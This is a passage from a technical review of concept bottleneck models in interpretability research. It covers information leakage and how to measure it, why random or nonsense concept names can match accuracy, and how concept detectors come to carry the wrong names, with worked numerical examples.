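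The first reason is that the concepts may not contain enough information. For example, yes/no answers about fur and tails can't separate cats from dogs. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a few unnamed yes/no units that the model learns for itself. A small network estimates the side channel from the named concepts alone, so the operator can choose between a more accurate prediction that uses the side channel and a less accurate one that depends only on the named concepts.

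The second reason is that separate detectors ignore which concepts tend to occur together. Suppose an image is blurred, and the detectors give it a 50 percent chance of fur and a 50 percent chance of scales. If the model treats these as independent, it assigns a 25 percent chance to an animal with both and 25 percent to one with neither. The final step can learn to allow for this if it receives the raw scores, but not if it receives only yes or no. The remedy is to predict the concepts in order and give each detector the earlier answers, so that a "yes" for fur can rule out scales.

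Yes/no scores create another problem for additive explanations. When the detectors are unsure, the model averages its predictions over the possible combinations of answers. Even if the final step is linear, so that each combination has an exact sum, the average of the resulting probabilities isn't generally the output of any single weighted sum of the detectors' probabilities.

In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues propose keeping graded scores but computing them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. They report that these scores don't contain leaked information.

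### Measuring leakage

Researchers define leakage using mutual information, written I(a; b) for two quantities a and b. A score has task leakage if it reveals more about the label than the true concept value does:

I(score; label) > I(concept; label)

It has leakage between concepts if the score for concept i reveals more about a different concept j than the true value of concept i does:

I(scoreᵢ; conceptⱼ) > I(conceptᵢ; conceptⱼ)

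In the example with two equally common spotted species, the true value of "spotted" never varies, so it gives 0 bits of information about the species. The score identifies the species, so it gives 1 bit.

Both comparisons are necessary. For example, a faulty "spotted" score might actually track horns in a set of four equally common species, one for each combination of spots and horns. The first comparison detects no leakage, because the score and the true "spotted" label each give 1 bit about the species. The second detects it, because the score gives 1 bit about horns while the true label gives 0.

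Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure a whole set of scores with a single number:

leakage = H(label | true concepts) − H(label | true concepts and scores)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. Each classifier's average error, measured by the same negative logarithm as before, estimates one of the two uncertainties. If the scores contain nothing new about the label, the second classifier has no advantage.

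The researchers tested this on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage. Reducing the leakage lowered the estimates in nearly all settings, though some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The result depends on how good the classifiers are. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable, and random forests were the least. In a preliminary test on jointly trained bottleneck models with artificial data, leakage fell as λ rose, as expected from the calculation for the spotted animals.

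A result of zero doesn't show that each score tracks only the concept it is named for. In the example with four species, spots and horns together identify the species, so the scores can't add any information about it and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero. The "spotted" score could still track horns, and every explanation would then credit the wrong concept. The measure can detect a leak only when the concepts leave some uncertainty about the label, so with a complete concept set it misses scores that leak information about one another's concepts.

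All of these measures also require the true concept values. Researchers have them for the birds and the x-rays, but not for most of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.

A cruder check is to train the final step twice, once on graded scores and once on yes/no scores, and compare the accuracies. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap as a sign that the concept set needs work. The concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as in the digit experiment, or too coarse. If they are too coarse, an expert might split "spotted" into "faintly spotted" and "boldly spotted", so that named concepts capture the information that leaked.

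### Penalizing everything else in the score

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from how researchers define the training task. Training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

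Their remedy adds the missing requirement that a score be predictable from the true concept value, because a score that varies among spotted animals must depend on something besides the presence of spots. The method sets a target score of +3 for every example with a concept and −3 for every example without it, and penalizes the squared distance from the target. These scores are on the logit scale, where 0.9 and 0.6 become 2.2 and 0.4. Their squared distances from +3 are 0.6 and 6.7, so the penalty mainly pulls species B's score up towards species A's. The method also adds random noise to each score, because the final step could otherwise still use a tiny difference by giving it a very large weight, as in the example with 0.99 and 0.97.

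The researchers tested this on five image collections, deliberately leaving some relevant attributes out of the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. A value of 0 percent means the scores gave no extra information about the omitted attributes.

| Images | Extra information, ordinary CBM | Extra information, strictest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary CBM | Accuracy, strictest penalty |
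|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (drawn shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two collections, the concepts contain little information about the object's shape, which the model has to predict. The ordinary bottleneck model was nearly always right anyway, so its scores must have encoded the shape. A reader would have seen color and size concepts add up to the correct answer without giving a real reason for it. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably regard the lost accuracy as accuracy that never came from the named concepts.

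The penalty was much less effective on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed less than a point of the extra information, and the researchers acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult when images vary widely.

The researchers' measure of extra information can also miss the most important leak. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the measured extra information was only 2.5 percent, yet the model predicted the shape perfectly. The measure covered the colors of the floor and walls, which the researchers had left out of the concept set, but not the shape itself.

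Ordinary bottleneck models even retained information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, for example, their scores removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about the object's orientation. Concept accuracy did not reveal any of this, since on the bird images it was 96.3 percent for the ordinary model and 95.8 percent with the strictest penalty.

Removing the extra information made corrections more reliable. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting many scores sometimes increased the error, because each correction erased leaked information that the final step relied on. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections, except on AwA2, where little information leaked to begin with and all methods performed about equally.

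### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because a concept set may leave out information the task needs. Labeling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Automatic methods for proposing concepts don't fully solve this, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the concept "scales" is missing, a model that uses only the true values of the other concepts may be unable to recognize reptiles. The missing information then has to reach the final step some other way, which is leakage by definition.

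He then answers two common objections. The first is that leakage prevents users from correcting a model. Several designs that leak on purpose respond to corrections about as well as models with little leakage, or better. Other leaky designs stop responding when the concept set is incomplete. He argues that a leaky model keeps responding only if corrections don't overwrite the leaked information and training prepares the final step to receive corrected values.

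The second objection is that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that nobody can test this claim without a definition of "interpretable", and that a leaky model can do as well as one with minimal leakage on the measures researchers commonly use. He adds that partial explanations are still useful, and that experts often give them too. He accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a problem for neural networks in general.

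He calls the acceptable kind "benign leakage". It requires that the model's internal representation divide into a part for each named concept and a remainder, and that the two satisfy these conditions:

1. Sufficiency. The remainder contains whatever the image reveals about the label that the concepts do not, or I(label; remainder | concepts) ≈ I(label; image | concepts).
2. Localization. What a concept contributes to predicting the label is in that concept's own part, so a user who corrects that part changes the concept and leaves the remainder alone.

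With benign leakage, the two spotted species might both have a "spotted" score of 1, while an unnamed unit is +1 for species A and −1 for species B. If the unnamed unit has a weight of 3 and the "spotted" score has a weight of 0, the logits are +3 and −3 as before. The model is just as accurate, but the "spotted" score no longer contributes to the sum, so setting it to its true value does not change the logits.

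To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label error to joint training, which he computes after replacing all the named scores with their true values. The final step can't find leaked information in true values, so it has to get the missing information from the remainder. He proves that, if localization holds, minimizing this error is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. With the true values in place, the lowest possible error is

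H(label | concepts) − I(label; remainder | concepts)

The first term doesn't depend on the model, so the only way to reduce the error is to put more of the missing information into the remainder.

He has no comparable proof for localization. He hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, he applied the second error to 22 units of an ordinary network without training them directly to match concepts. The units learned to predict their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81, and the network became more accurate when he set the units to the concepts' true values.

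The main experiment used the photographs of 200 bird species but only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model used only the named concepts, and its final step learned from their true values. The other used the same concepts plus 500 unnamed activations, and its training included the second label error.

| | Named concepts only | With 500 unnamed activations |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
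| Mean AUC of the concept scores | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The larger model also became more accurate as users corrected its concepts, and it stayed ahead of the smaller one overall. Both models had a linear final step, so Espinosa Zarlenga compared their five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models had 4.31 of the five in common. Two versions of the smaller model that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, which is not significantly different. Without the second label error, the larger model shared only 2.01 with the smaller one.

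The results on corrections also held on four more image tasks, including one that used only 9 of 85 animal attributes. On that task, models with the second error and no separate remainder started out more accurate than the model with minimal leakage, but lost accuracy as users corrected their concepts. The leaked information was in the concept scores, so the corrections overwrote it.

### What the unnamed terms contribute

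The bird experiment makes a good case that a model can be accurate, correctable and partly explained by named concepts. It doesn't show that the named concepts explain most of any decision. The larger model's logit for a species is

b + (22 named contributions) + (500 unnamed contributions)

and the question for an additive explanation is how much of the total comes from the second group.

The accuracy gap gives a rough idea of what the named terms leave out. The gap is 25.7 percentage points, so on at least a quarter of the photographs, the larger model identified the right species and the smaller model, using the named concepts, did not. Some of the gap may instead arise because the smaller model's final step was trained on true concept values but then had to work with imperfect scores.

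The largest weights in the two models overlap far more than expected by chance. Five entries picked at random from the larger model's 522 would match the other list 0.05 times on average. The overlap shows that the two models rank the named concepts in much the same way, but it places no limit on the unnamed contributions, for two reasons.

Many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. Suppose the five largest weights belong to named concepts and each equals 1, with scores of 1, so that together they contribute 5. If the 500 unnamed activations each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, they contribute 50. Real contributions would have mixed signs and would partly cancel, but a reader can't tell by how much from the top five weights alone.

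The size of an unnamed weight is also partly arbitrary. A named score runs from 0 to 1, while the unnamed activations have no fixed range. If you multiplied all the unnamed activations by 100 and divided their weights by 100, the model would compute the same logits, but the unnamed weights might all drop out of the top five. A ranking by weight can therefore differ from a ranking by contribution, as with the truth probe.

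A model can respond well to corrections of its named concept scores even when those concepts explain little of its decisions. If a logit is 2 × spots + 10 × unnamed, correcting the "spotted" score will fix some close decisions, and accuracy will rise with each correction, but the unnamed term can still dominate almost every decision.

A concept AUC of 0.937 isn't evidence that the named scores are free of leakage, either. In the spotted example, the detector could have a perfect AUC while leaking the species, as long as every animal without spots scored below 0.6. Training with true values should reduce the final step's reliance on such leaks. But the larger model also trained on its own graded scores, so someone would have to measure the leakage in the 22 named scores separately.

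An explanation would be more informative if it listed the unnamed total on its own line. If the invented lesion classifier's sum included "unnamed, +0.2", a doctor could fairly conclude that asymmetry and the border drove the score. If that line were +4, the doctor would know that most of the melanoma score came from unnamed activations. Steerling-8B's residual is the equivalent term in a language model. For a classifier with many classes, the useful figure is the difference between the unnamed totals of the top two classes, since a term that raises every class's score equally doesn't change the choice. A developer could also replace the unnamed activations with their averages and count how many decisions change.

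If a model's final step receives only yes/no concept values, those values and their weights fully explain its decision, even when the decision is wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set can't fully explain its predictions, even without leakage, but this applies to explaining the correct label, not the model's decision. The larger bird model is more accurate, but its concept scores and weights explain its decisions less completely.

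There are two reasons to choose a less accurate model that has no unnamed part. First, the unnamed part may respond to something like a ruler in the photograph. A dermatologist could correct the asymmetry and border scores for every photograph, see the accuracy improve, and never learn that the classifier was also responding to rulers. Second, the law requires reasons for some decisions, and a lender can't give "unnamed, −4" as a reason for refusing a loan.

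## Why unrelated concept names can give the same accuracy

A model can bypass the meanings of its named concepts even without unnamed units. If it has enough concepts, its final step can recover the underlying network's information from their scores, whatever the concepts are called. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottleneck models with concepts such as "magistrate" and "ecclesiastical", taken from an article on Roman law, and others with random strings such as "yeoxs". The models still labeled more than 85 percent of object photographs correctly.

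### Two linear layers make one

Many recent bottleneck models start from a trained network and leave it frozen. A concept layer multiplies the network's activations, a, by a matrix C that has one row (a direction) per concept. The final step multiplies the resulting scores by a second matrix, V:

logits = V(Ca) + b = (VC)a + b

The product VC is a single matrix, so a linear classifier could compute the same thing from the activations without any concepts. The one limit the concepts impose is that each class's weights on the activations must be a combination of the concept directions. This limit disappears once there are as many independent directions as the activations have dimensions, because every set of weights is then such a combination.

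Suppose a network has only two activations, which are 3 and 1 for a certain lesion, and its own classifier gives them weights of 2 and −1. The decision score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Two different pairs of concepts reproduce it:

| Pair | Direction | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

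The first score is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, and the others work the same way. In each pair, the directions multiplied by their weights add up to the original (2, −1). For pair A, 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1) = (2, −1). Both models therefore agree with the original classifier on every lesion.

If somebody labeled the two directions in each pair "asymmetry" and "irregular border", a doctor would conclude from pair A that both signs pointed to melanoma, and from pair B that an irregular border counted against it. Both sums are arithmetically correct, and each correctly predicts what its own model does when someone changes a score. Only evidence that a pair's directions respond to asymmetry and irregular borders in actual photographs could favor that pair, and the models' accuracy doesn't provide such evidence.

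When there are more concepts than dimensions, some scores are always combinations of others. Fixing the names doesn't determine a single explanation either, because many sets of weights give the same decisions, as they did when the asymmetry and border scores were always equal.

### How many random concepts are enough

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how well a final step can imitate a network's own linear classifier when the concept directions are random. Let d be the number of dimensions in the activations, k the number of concepts, and w the weights that the classifier uses for one class. With the best possible final step, and fewer concepts than dimensions,

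expected squared error of the logit ≤ λ × ‖w‖² × (1 − k/d)

Here ‖w‖² is the squared length of w, and λ is the variance of the activations along the direction where they vary most. Once k reaches d, the error is zero.

We can split w into a weighted sum of the k directions and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The final step can reproduce the weighted sum exactly, so the error in the logit comes from the remainder. Random directions are equally likely to point any way, so on average the weighted sum has k/d of w's squared length and the remainder has 1 − k/d. The average squared error in the logit is at most λ times the remainder's squared length.

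In the two-dimensional example, w is (2, −1) and its squared length is 5. A single concept with direction (1, 1) leaves 4.5 of this unexplained, while one with direction (1, 0) leaves 1. The average over all directions is 2.5, which is half of 5, matching the formula for k/d = 1/2.

The theorem is about logits, and accuracy may hold up with even fewer concepts, since an error changes the verdict only if it changes which class has the highest logit. Real activations may also not use all their dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to recover them exactly. For example, if a network has three activations but the third always equals the sum of the first two, two random concepts will do. Passing each score through an invertible curve, such as tanh, doesn't prevent this if the final step is flexible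 enough to undo the curve. (A plain weighted sum isn't.)

Their experiments fit the theory. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models of the same size that used random directions. The concept names came from several sources, including GPT-3 and a database of general knowledge, so one badly chosen list can't explain the result.

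### Roman law and random strings

Tapli and colleagues used names instead of random directions. They took nouns, adjectives and verbs from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, and generated 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters. SAIL, a model that matches images with text, scored how similar each photograph was to each term. It returns a score for any text, whether "antennae" or "yeoxs". They then trained the concept layer to predict these scores from the activations of a separate, frozen network.

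On photographs from the 100 classes of ImageNet100, a linear classifier with no concepts was 91.30 percent accurate. A linear bottleneck with sensible concepts, which GPT-3 had proposed for these classes, was 87.96 percent accurate, and replacing those concepts with nonsense made almost no difference to the accuracy.

Tapli and colleagues propose a nonlinear concept encoder, which computes the scores with two linear layers and a ReLU between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. The final step is still a weighted sum of the scores, so the explanation keeps its form. Accuracy fell to 82.27 percent but recovered to 85.56 percent with distillation, which also trains the final step to match the outputs of the classifier without concepts.

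The choice of names now affected accuracy. With random strings as concepts, the nonlinear model's accuracy was about 25 points lower and varied more between training runs. Even with these meaningless strings, though, it was about 60 percent, on a task where guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

The paper's claim that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts is therefore too strong. The encoder computes its scores as C₂ × ReLU(C₁a), and the final step multiplies them by V, so V and C₂ still merge into one matrix. The model is then a linear classifier on the hidden units, ReLU(C₁a), instead of on the original activations. The choice of concepts probably matters because the encoder learns these hidden units by predicting concept scores, and predicting scores for random strings produces less useful units. Distillation makes the claim more doubtful, since it trains the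 bottleneck to copy a classifier that uses no concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled models need checking for leakage.

They also suggest a way to screen a list of concepts before training. For each photograph, they turn the 100 highest similarity scores into probabilities and compute their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.605 when all 100 score the same. On ImageNet100, with SAIL's scores, the average entropy was 3.660 for the sensible concepts, 4.504 for Roman law and 4.565 for random strings. But the result depends on which model supplies the scores. With CLIP, on photographs of birds, the Roman-law terms looked slightly better than real bird attributes, with an entropy of 4.422 compared with 4.456.

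### Limiting the number of concepts

Copying a classifier usually takes many random directions because each one matches the class poorly. A model that can use only a few concepts per class should therefore need better ones. Srivastava and colleagues measure how many concepts a model uses by the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. To reach a chosen NEC, they start with a strong sparsity penalty on the final step, relax it gradually until the average is close to the target, and then delete the smallest weights to match it exactly.

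These are the accuracies at an NEC of 5. LF-CBM is an earlier method that takes its concept scores from CLIP, and VLG-CBM is the researchers' own, which gets its concept labels from an object detector:

| Photographs | Frozen network | Random directions | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
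| Birds | Trained on birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

In most rows, the limit works as intended, and random directions are much less accurate. The exception is the network already trained to recognize these birds, where random directions beat LF-CBM's named concepts by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. Its activations may already separate the species so clearly that a few directions picked from 512 random ones can tell many of them apart. So an NEC of 5 doesn't guarantee that accuracy depends on what the concepts mean.

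A low NEC does make it possible to print the whole explanation. Many bottleneck models use hundreds of concepts but show the reader only the top five. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49 percent of LF-CBM's decisions changed, as did 81 and 98 percent of the decisions of two other models without a limit. For VLG-CBM, only 0.12 percent changed, but a small change was almost certain because it already used an average of five concepts per species.

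When there are few classes, a low NEC can leave the model with too few concepts. With three classes and an NEC of 5, it can use at most 15, however varied the images are. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives the example of pineapples, which may be peeled or growing in a field. Recognizing both may take many concepts, though any one picture needs only a few. The paper therefore proposes the number of contributing concepts, or NCC, which counts contributions instead of weights. For each image and class, NCC ranks the contributions by size, ignoring their signs, and counts how many of the largest it takes to cover a chosen share of the total, usually 95 percent. It then averages these counts. If the contributions are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 5, and 95 percent of it is 4.75. The three largest add up to 4.5 and the four largest to 4.8, so the count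 is 4.

Ignoring the signs can make an explanation look more complete than it is. Suppose the contributions are +10, −9.5 and −1. Their sizes total 20.5, and the first two cover just over 95 percent of that, so the count is 2. Those two add up to +0.5, but all three add up to −0.5, so a reader who saw only the first two would expect the opposite verdict.

A more serious problem is that limiting the number of concepts doesn't restrict what each concept can encode. The same paper found this in VLG-CBM, which first assigns concepts to classes and then has the object detector look for each concept only in images of its own classes. A concept assigned to a single species can therefore have positive labels only on pictures of that species, so learning to detect the concept is practically the same as learning to detect the species.

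To test this, the researchers replaced every bird concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza", keeping the number of concepts and their assignments to species the same. They included the word "bird" to make the object detector more likely to find the concept in some of the images. With these phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted network at an NCC of about 1.5. A reader would have seen a short explanation for each decision, with one or two concepts unrelated to the bird.

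When the researchers had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell sharply for both real and random concepts, though real concepts did slightly better at low counts. Their method, which takes its concepts from an SAE, had a clearer advantage over random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but this had mostly disappeared by an NCC of 10. They concede that even with a limit on NCC, models with random words are far more accurate than chance.

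*Concept Flow Models* (2026) restricts the model differently, by replacing the single final step with a tree of smaller decisions. Each decision has its own concepts, so a prediction depends only on the concepts along one path. An ordinary bottleneck needs a number of random concepts roughly proportional to d to keep the classes separable. According to the paper, a tree with m decision points needs about m times as many, because each point requires its own set. With d = 512 and 20 decision points, that is roughly 10,000 random concepts instead of 500. This makes wholesale copying harder, but an easy split between two groups of classes might need far fewer random concepts than estimated.

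### A control with random concepts

A reader can learn little about the concepts from accuracy alone, and should also ask how accurate the same model would be with meaningless ones. The comparison is fair only if both versions use the same frozen network, number of concepts, limit on concepts per decision and training for the final step.

The simplest version uses random directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues draw every number in the concept matrix from a standard normal distribution, scale each direction to a length of 1, freeze the matrix and train only the final step. Repeating this with several draws is useful because one draw may do well by chance. In the two-dimensional example, a single random direction could leave almost all of the classifier's weights unexplained or almost none.

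The other version replaces the names with random phrases and reruns the whole procedure, including the labeling of images. This takes more work, but it can expose problems that random directions miss because they never go through the labeling step. On CLIP's activations, VLG-CBM beat random directions by 35 points on the bird photographs. This lead is weaker evidence for its concepts than it looks, because the labels revealed the species. The test with random phrases exposed this problem on a different network.

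If a dataset includes concepts that are plainly irrelevant to the task, another check takes less work. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that earlier researchers restricted the bottleneck to such concepts and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy well above guessing is a sign of leakage.

When named and random concepts give the same accuracy, the names may still be right. If there are at least as many independent concepts as dimensions and no limit on the final step, even a perfect set of lesion detectors would give the same accuracy as random directions, because both let the final step copy the original classifier. The match means only that accuracy is no evidence for the names, so other evidence is needed.

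If the model is much more accurate with the named concepts than with random directions, the concepts' directions are more useful for the task, but their names could still be wrong. Swapping the labels "asymmetry" and "irregular border" after training would change neither the model's accuracy nor its lead over the random version.

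## How a concept gets the wrong name

A concept score can be free of leakage and still measure something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose the invented lesion classifier learned from photographs taken at two hospitals. One has white lighting and puts a ruler in every picture, while the other has yellow lighting and never uses rulers. The "ruler" detector scores 1 under white lighting and 0 under yellow, whether or not a ruler is present. Its scores match the true ruler labels on every photograph, so its accuracy is perfect. They also contain no more information about the diagnosis than the true labels do, so the leakage measures are zero.

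A manager who sees "ruler, +0.5" in the explanations might ban rulers at the first hospital. The classifier's accuracy would stay the same, because the lighting hasn't changed, and the manager might conclude that the ban had solved the problem with no downside. But every photograph from that hospital would still get an extra 0.5 towards melanoma. The developers should have corrected the colors instead.

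A concept usually gets its name from human annotators, a model that matches images with text, or a language model given the inputs that activate a feature.

### Human labels

When people label the training images, their mistakes can do a lot of damage. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped some of the yes/no concept labels for the photographs of 200 bird species:

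| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

Overall concept accuracy looks tolerable throughout because flipping labels barely affected most concepts. About 23 percent of the concepts accounted for most of the loss. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6 percent on these concepts and 98.6 percent on the rest. The less accurate concepts were also the ones that mattered most to the model's decisions, since they included all five of the concepts with the largest weights for 189 of the 200 species.

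Random labeling mistakes mostly make a detector less accurate, but consistent ones can teach it a different concept. If annotators marked "irregular border" whenever a lesion was dark, the detector would learn to recognize darkness, and its output would match their labels perfectly.

A detector can also learn the wrong concept from correct labels if the named attribute always occurs with others. This problem is extreme in the bird photographs. Annotators often disagreed about single images, so researchers usually give every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A detector for "blue crown" can then succeed by recognizing blue jays.

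*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 38,400 realistic generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators asked for such a bird tend to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of some bird with a yellow crown, and kept the two similar during the early steps. An image model and human volunteers then removed the failures.

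| Training of the bottleneck model | Correct on ordinary photographs | Reports the new attribute | Stops reporting the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95.9% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint | 96.1% | 34.3% | 54.0% |

Human volunteers recognized the new attribute 94.0 percent of the time, so the pictures were clear enough. The independently trained model still marked the old attribute as present in about half of them. Its "blue crown" score is evidently based in large part on the rest of the bird. The last two columns are both necessary because a detector that always outputs "no" would score perfectly on the old attributes while missing every new one. One model came close to this, scoring 100 percent on the old attributes and 0.39 percent on the new ones. Some errors may also have occurred because the pictures were synthetic rather than because the combinations were unusual.

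### Detectors that look in the wrong place

Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that ordinary bottleneck training does not specify which part of the image a detector should use. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested which parts detectors use by blacking out parts of photographs. If a "tail color" detector uses the tail, hiding the tail should change its score a lot, and hiding another part should change it very little.

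On the birds, hiding the part a concept described changed the average concept score by 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one picture, the model still predicted the tail's color after the tail was hidden, presumably by using the body or head. The difference was larger (0.144 against 0.095) on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Objects in a scene can appear in more varied combinations than a bird's parts, which nearly always appear together.

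Raman and colleagues also proved that if other concepts predict the named one well, a detector can achieve low error using only those others. For example, if the tail matches the body in 95 percent of birds, a detector that looks only at the body gets the tail right 95 percent of the time.

Correlation may not be the only cause of a wrong name. The researchers trained detectors on simple drawings in which the shape in one position gave no information about the shapes in others. The detectors were perfectly accurate, yet deliberately chosen changes outside the relevant area could move their scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for the deepest networks. This is weaker evidence of a wrong name than the bird result, because the changes could be any size and were designed to mislead the detector, so they show what can disturb it rather than what it normally uses. When the researchers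 blacked out shapes instead, the deepest ordinary model's score changed by 0.500 for the relevant shape and 0.052 for the others, so it was mainly using the right part of the drawing.

### Similarity to text

Many recent bottleneck models get their labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP rather than from experts. CLIP scores any phrase, including one for something a photograph cannot show. If a lesion classifier's concepts included "itchy", CLIP would still produce a score, perhaps based on redness or scratch marks. A doctor might read "itchy, +0.8" as evidence about a symptom the patient never had.

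These models also report attributes that are absent. Bader and colleagues had CLIP and similar models choose among the possible values of an attribute, such as crown colors. In 18 to 27 percent of cases, the models picked the value that the researchers had removed. Random choice would have picked it about 9 percent of the time.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares bottleneck models that learned from vision-language models with one that learned from human labels. The researchers, Debole and colleagues, gave every model the same list of concepts, so the differences could not come from badly chosen concepts. They used three sets of images:

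- Shapes3D has drawn objects and 42 concepts. The task is to say whether the picture contains a red pill shape.
- CelebA has celebrity faces and 39 concepts, such as glasses. The task is to predict whether the dataset labels the person male or female.
- CUB has the 200 bird species and 112 concepts.

The table compares the model that learned from human labels with the CLIP-based LF-CBM and with VLG-CBM, which relies on an object detector. It gives F1 for the label predictions and AUC for the concepts:

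| Images | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| CelebA | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Birds | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 |

LF-CBM predicted the labels about as well as the model with human labels did, although its concepts were far worse. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing and would mean that many detectors gave higher scores to images without the concept. Because that is surprising, the gap between the models is safer evidence than the exact values. A reversed detector needn't lower a model's accuracy, because the final step can give it a negative weight, but "necktie" would then appear in an explanation as evidence against "male".

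The vision-language models' labels were often poor. On Shapes3D, CLIP's labels had a precision and recall of about 0.3, perhaps because the dataset's drawings are unlike CLIP's training images. The object detector did much better on the birds (precision 0.97, recall 0.90), and VLG-CBM's concepts were correspondingly better there. Debole and colleagues tested fairly small models and expect larger ones to give better labels, but even a detector trained on perfect labels could confuse the crown with the rest of the bird.

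### Descriptions by a language model

Researchers usually name an SAE feature by showing a language model the text fragments that activate the feature most strongly and asking what they have in common, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). The answers tend to be too general. In an early project, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, then had a language model predict each neuron's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect.

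*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains why broad names pass the most common check, in which people look at the inputs that activate a neuron and say whether the name fits. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed name | Active images that fit the name | Images fitting the name that are active | Overlap |
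|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of images that are active and fit the name, divided by the number that are active, fit the name, or both. Looking only at active images isn't enough to tell "pet" from "animal", because both names fit all three, and looking only at images that fit the name isn't enough to tell "pet" from "dog".

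Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by deleting half of a concept's labels, or by adding extra ones, and checking whether the score dropped. Only five measures passed both tests, including the overlap, F1 and ordinary correlation. AUC, which many studies of concepts report, failed. Suppose 10,000 images include 50 dogs and 50 cats, and a feature is active on exactly those 100. Scored as a "dog" detector, it has an AUC of 0.9975, because the 50 cats make up only about 0.5% of the images without dogs.

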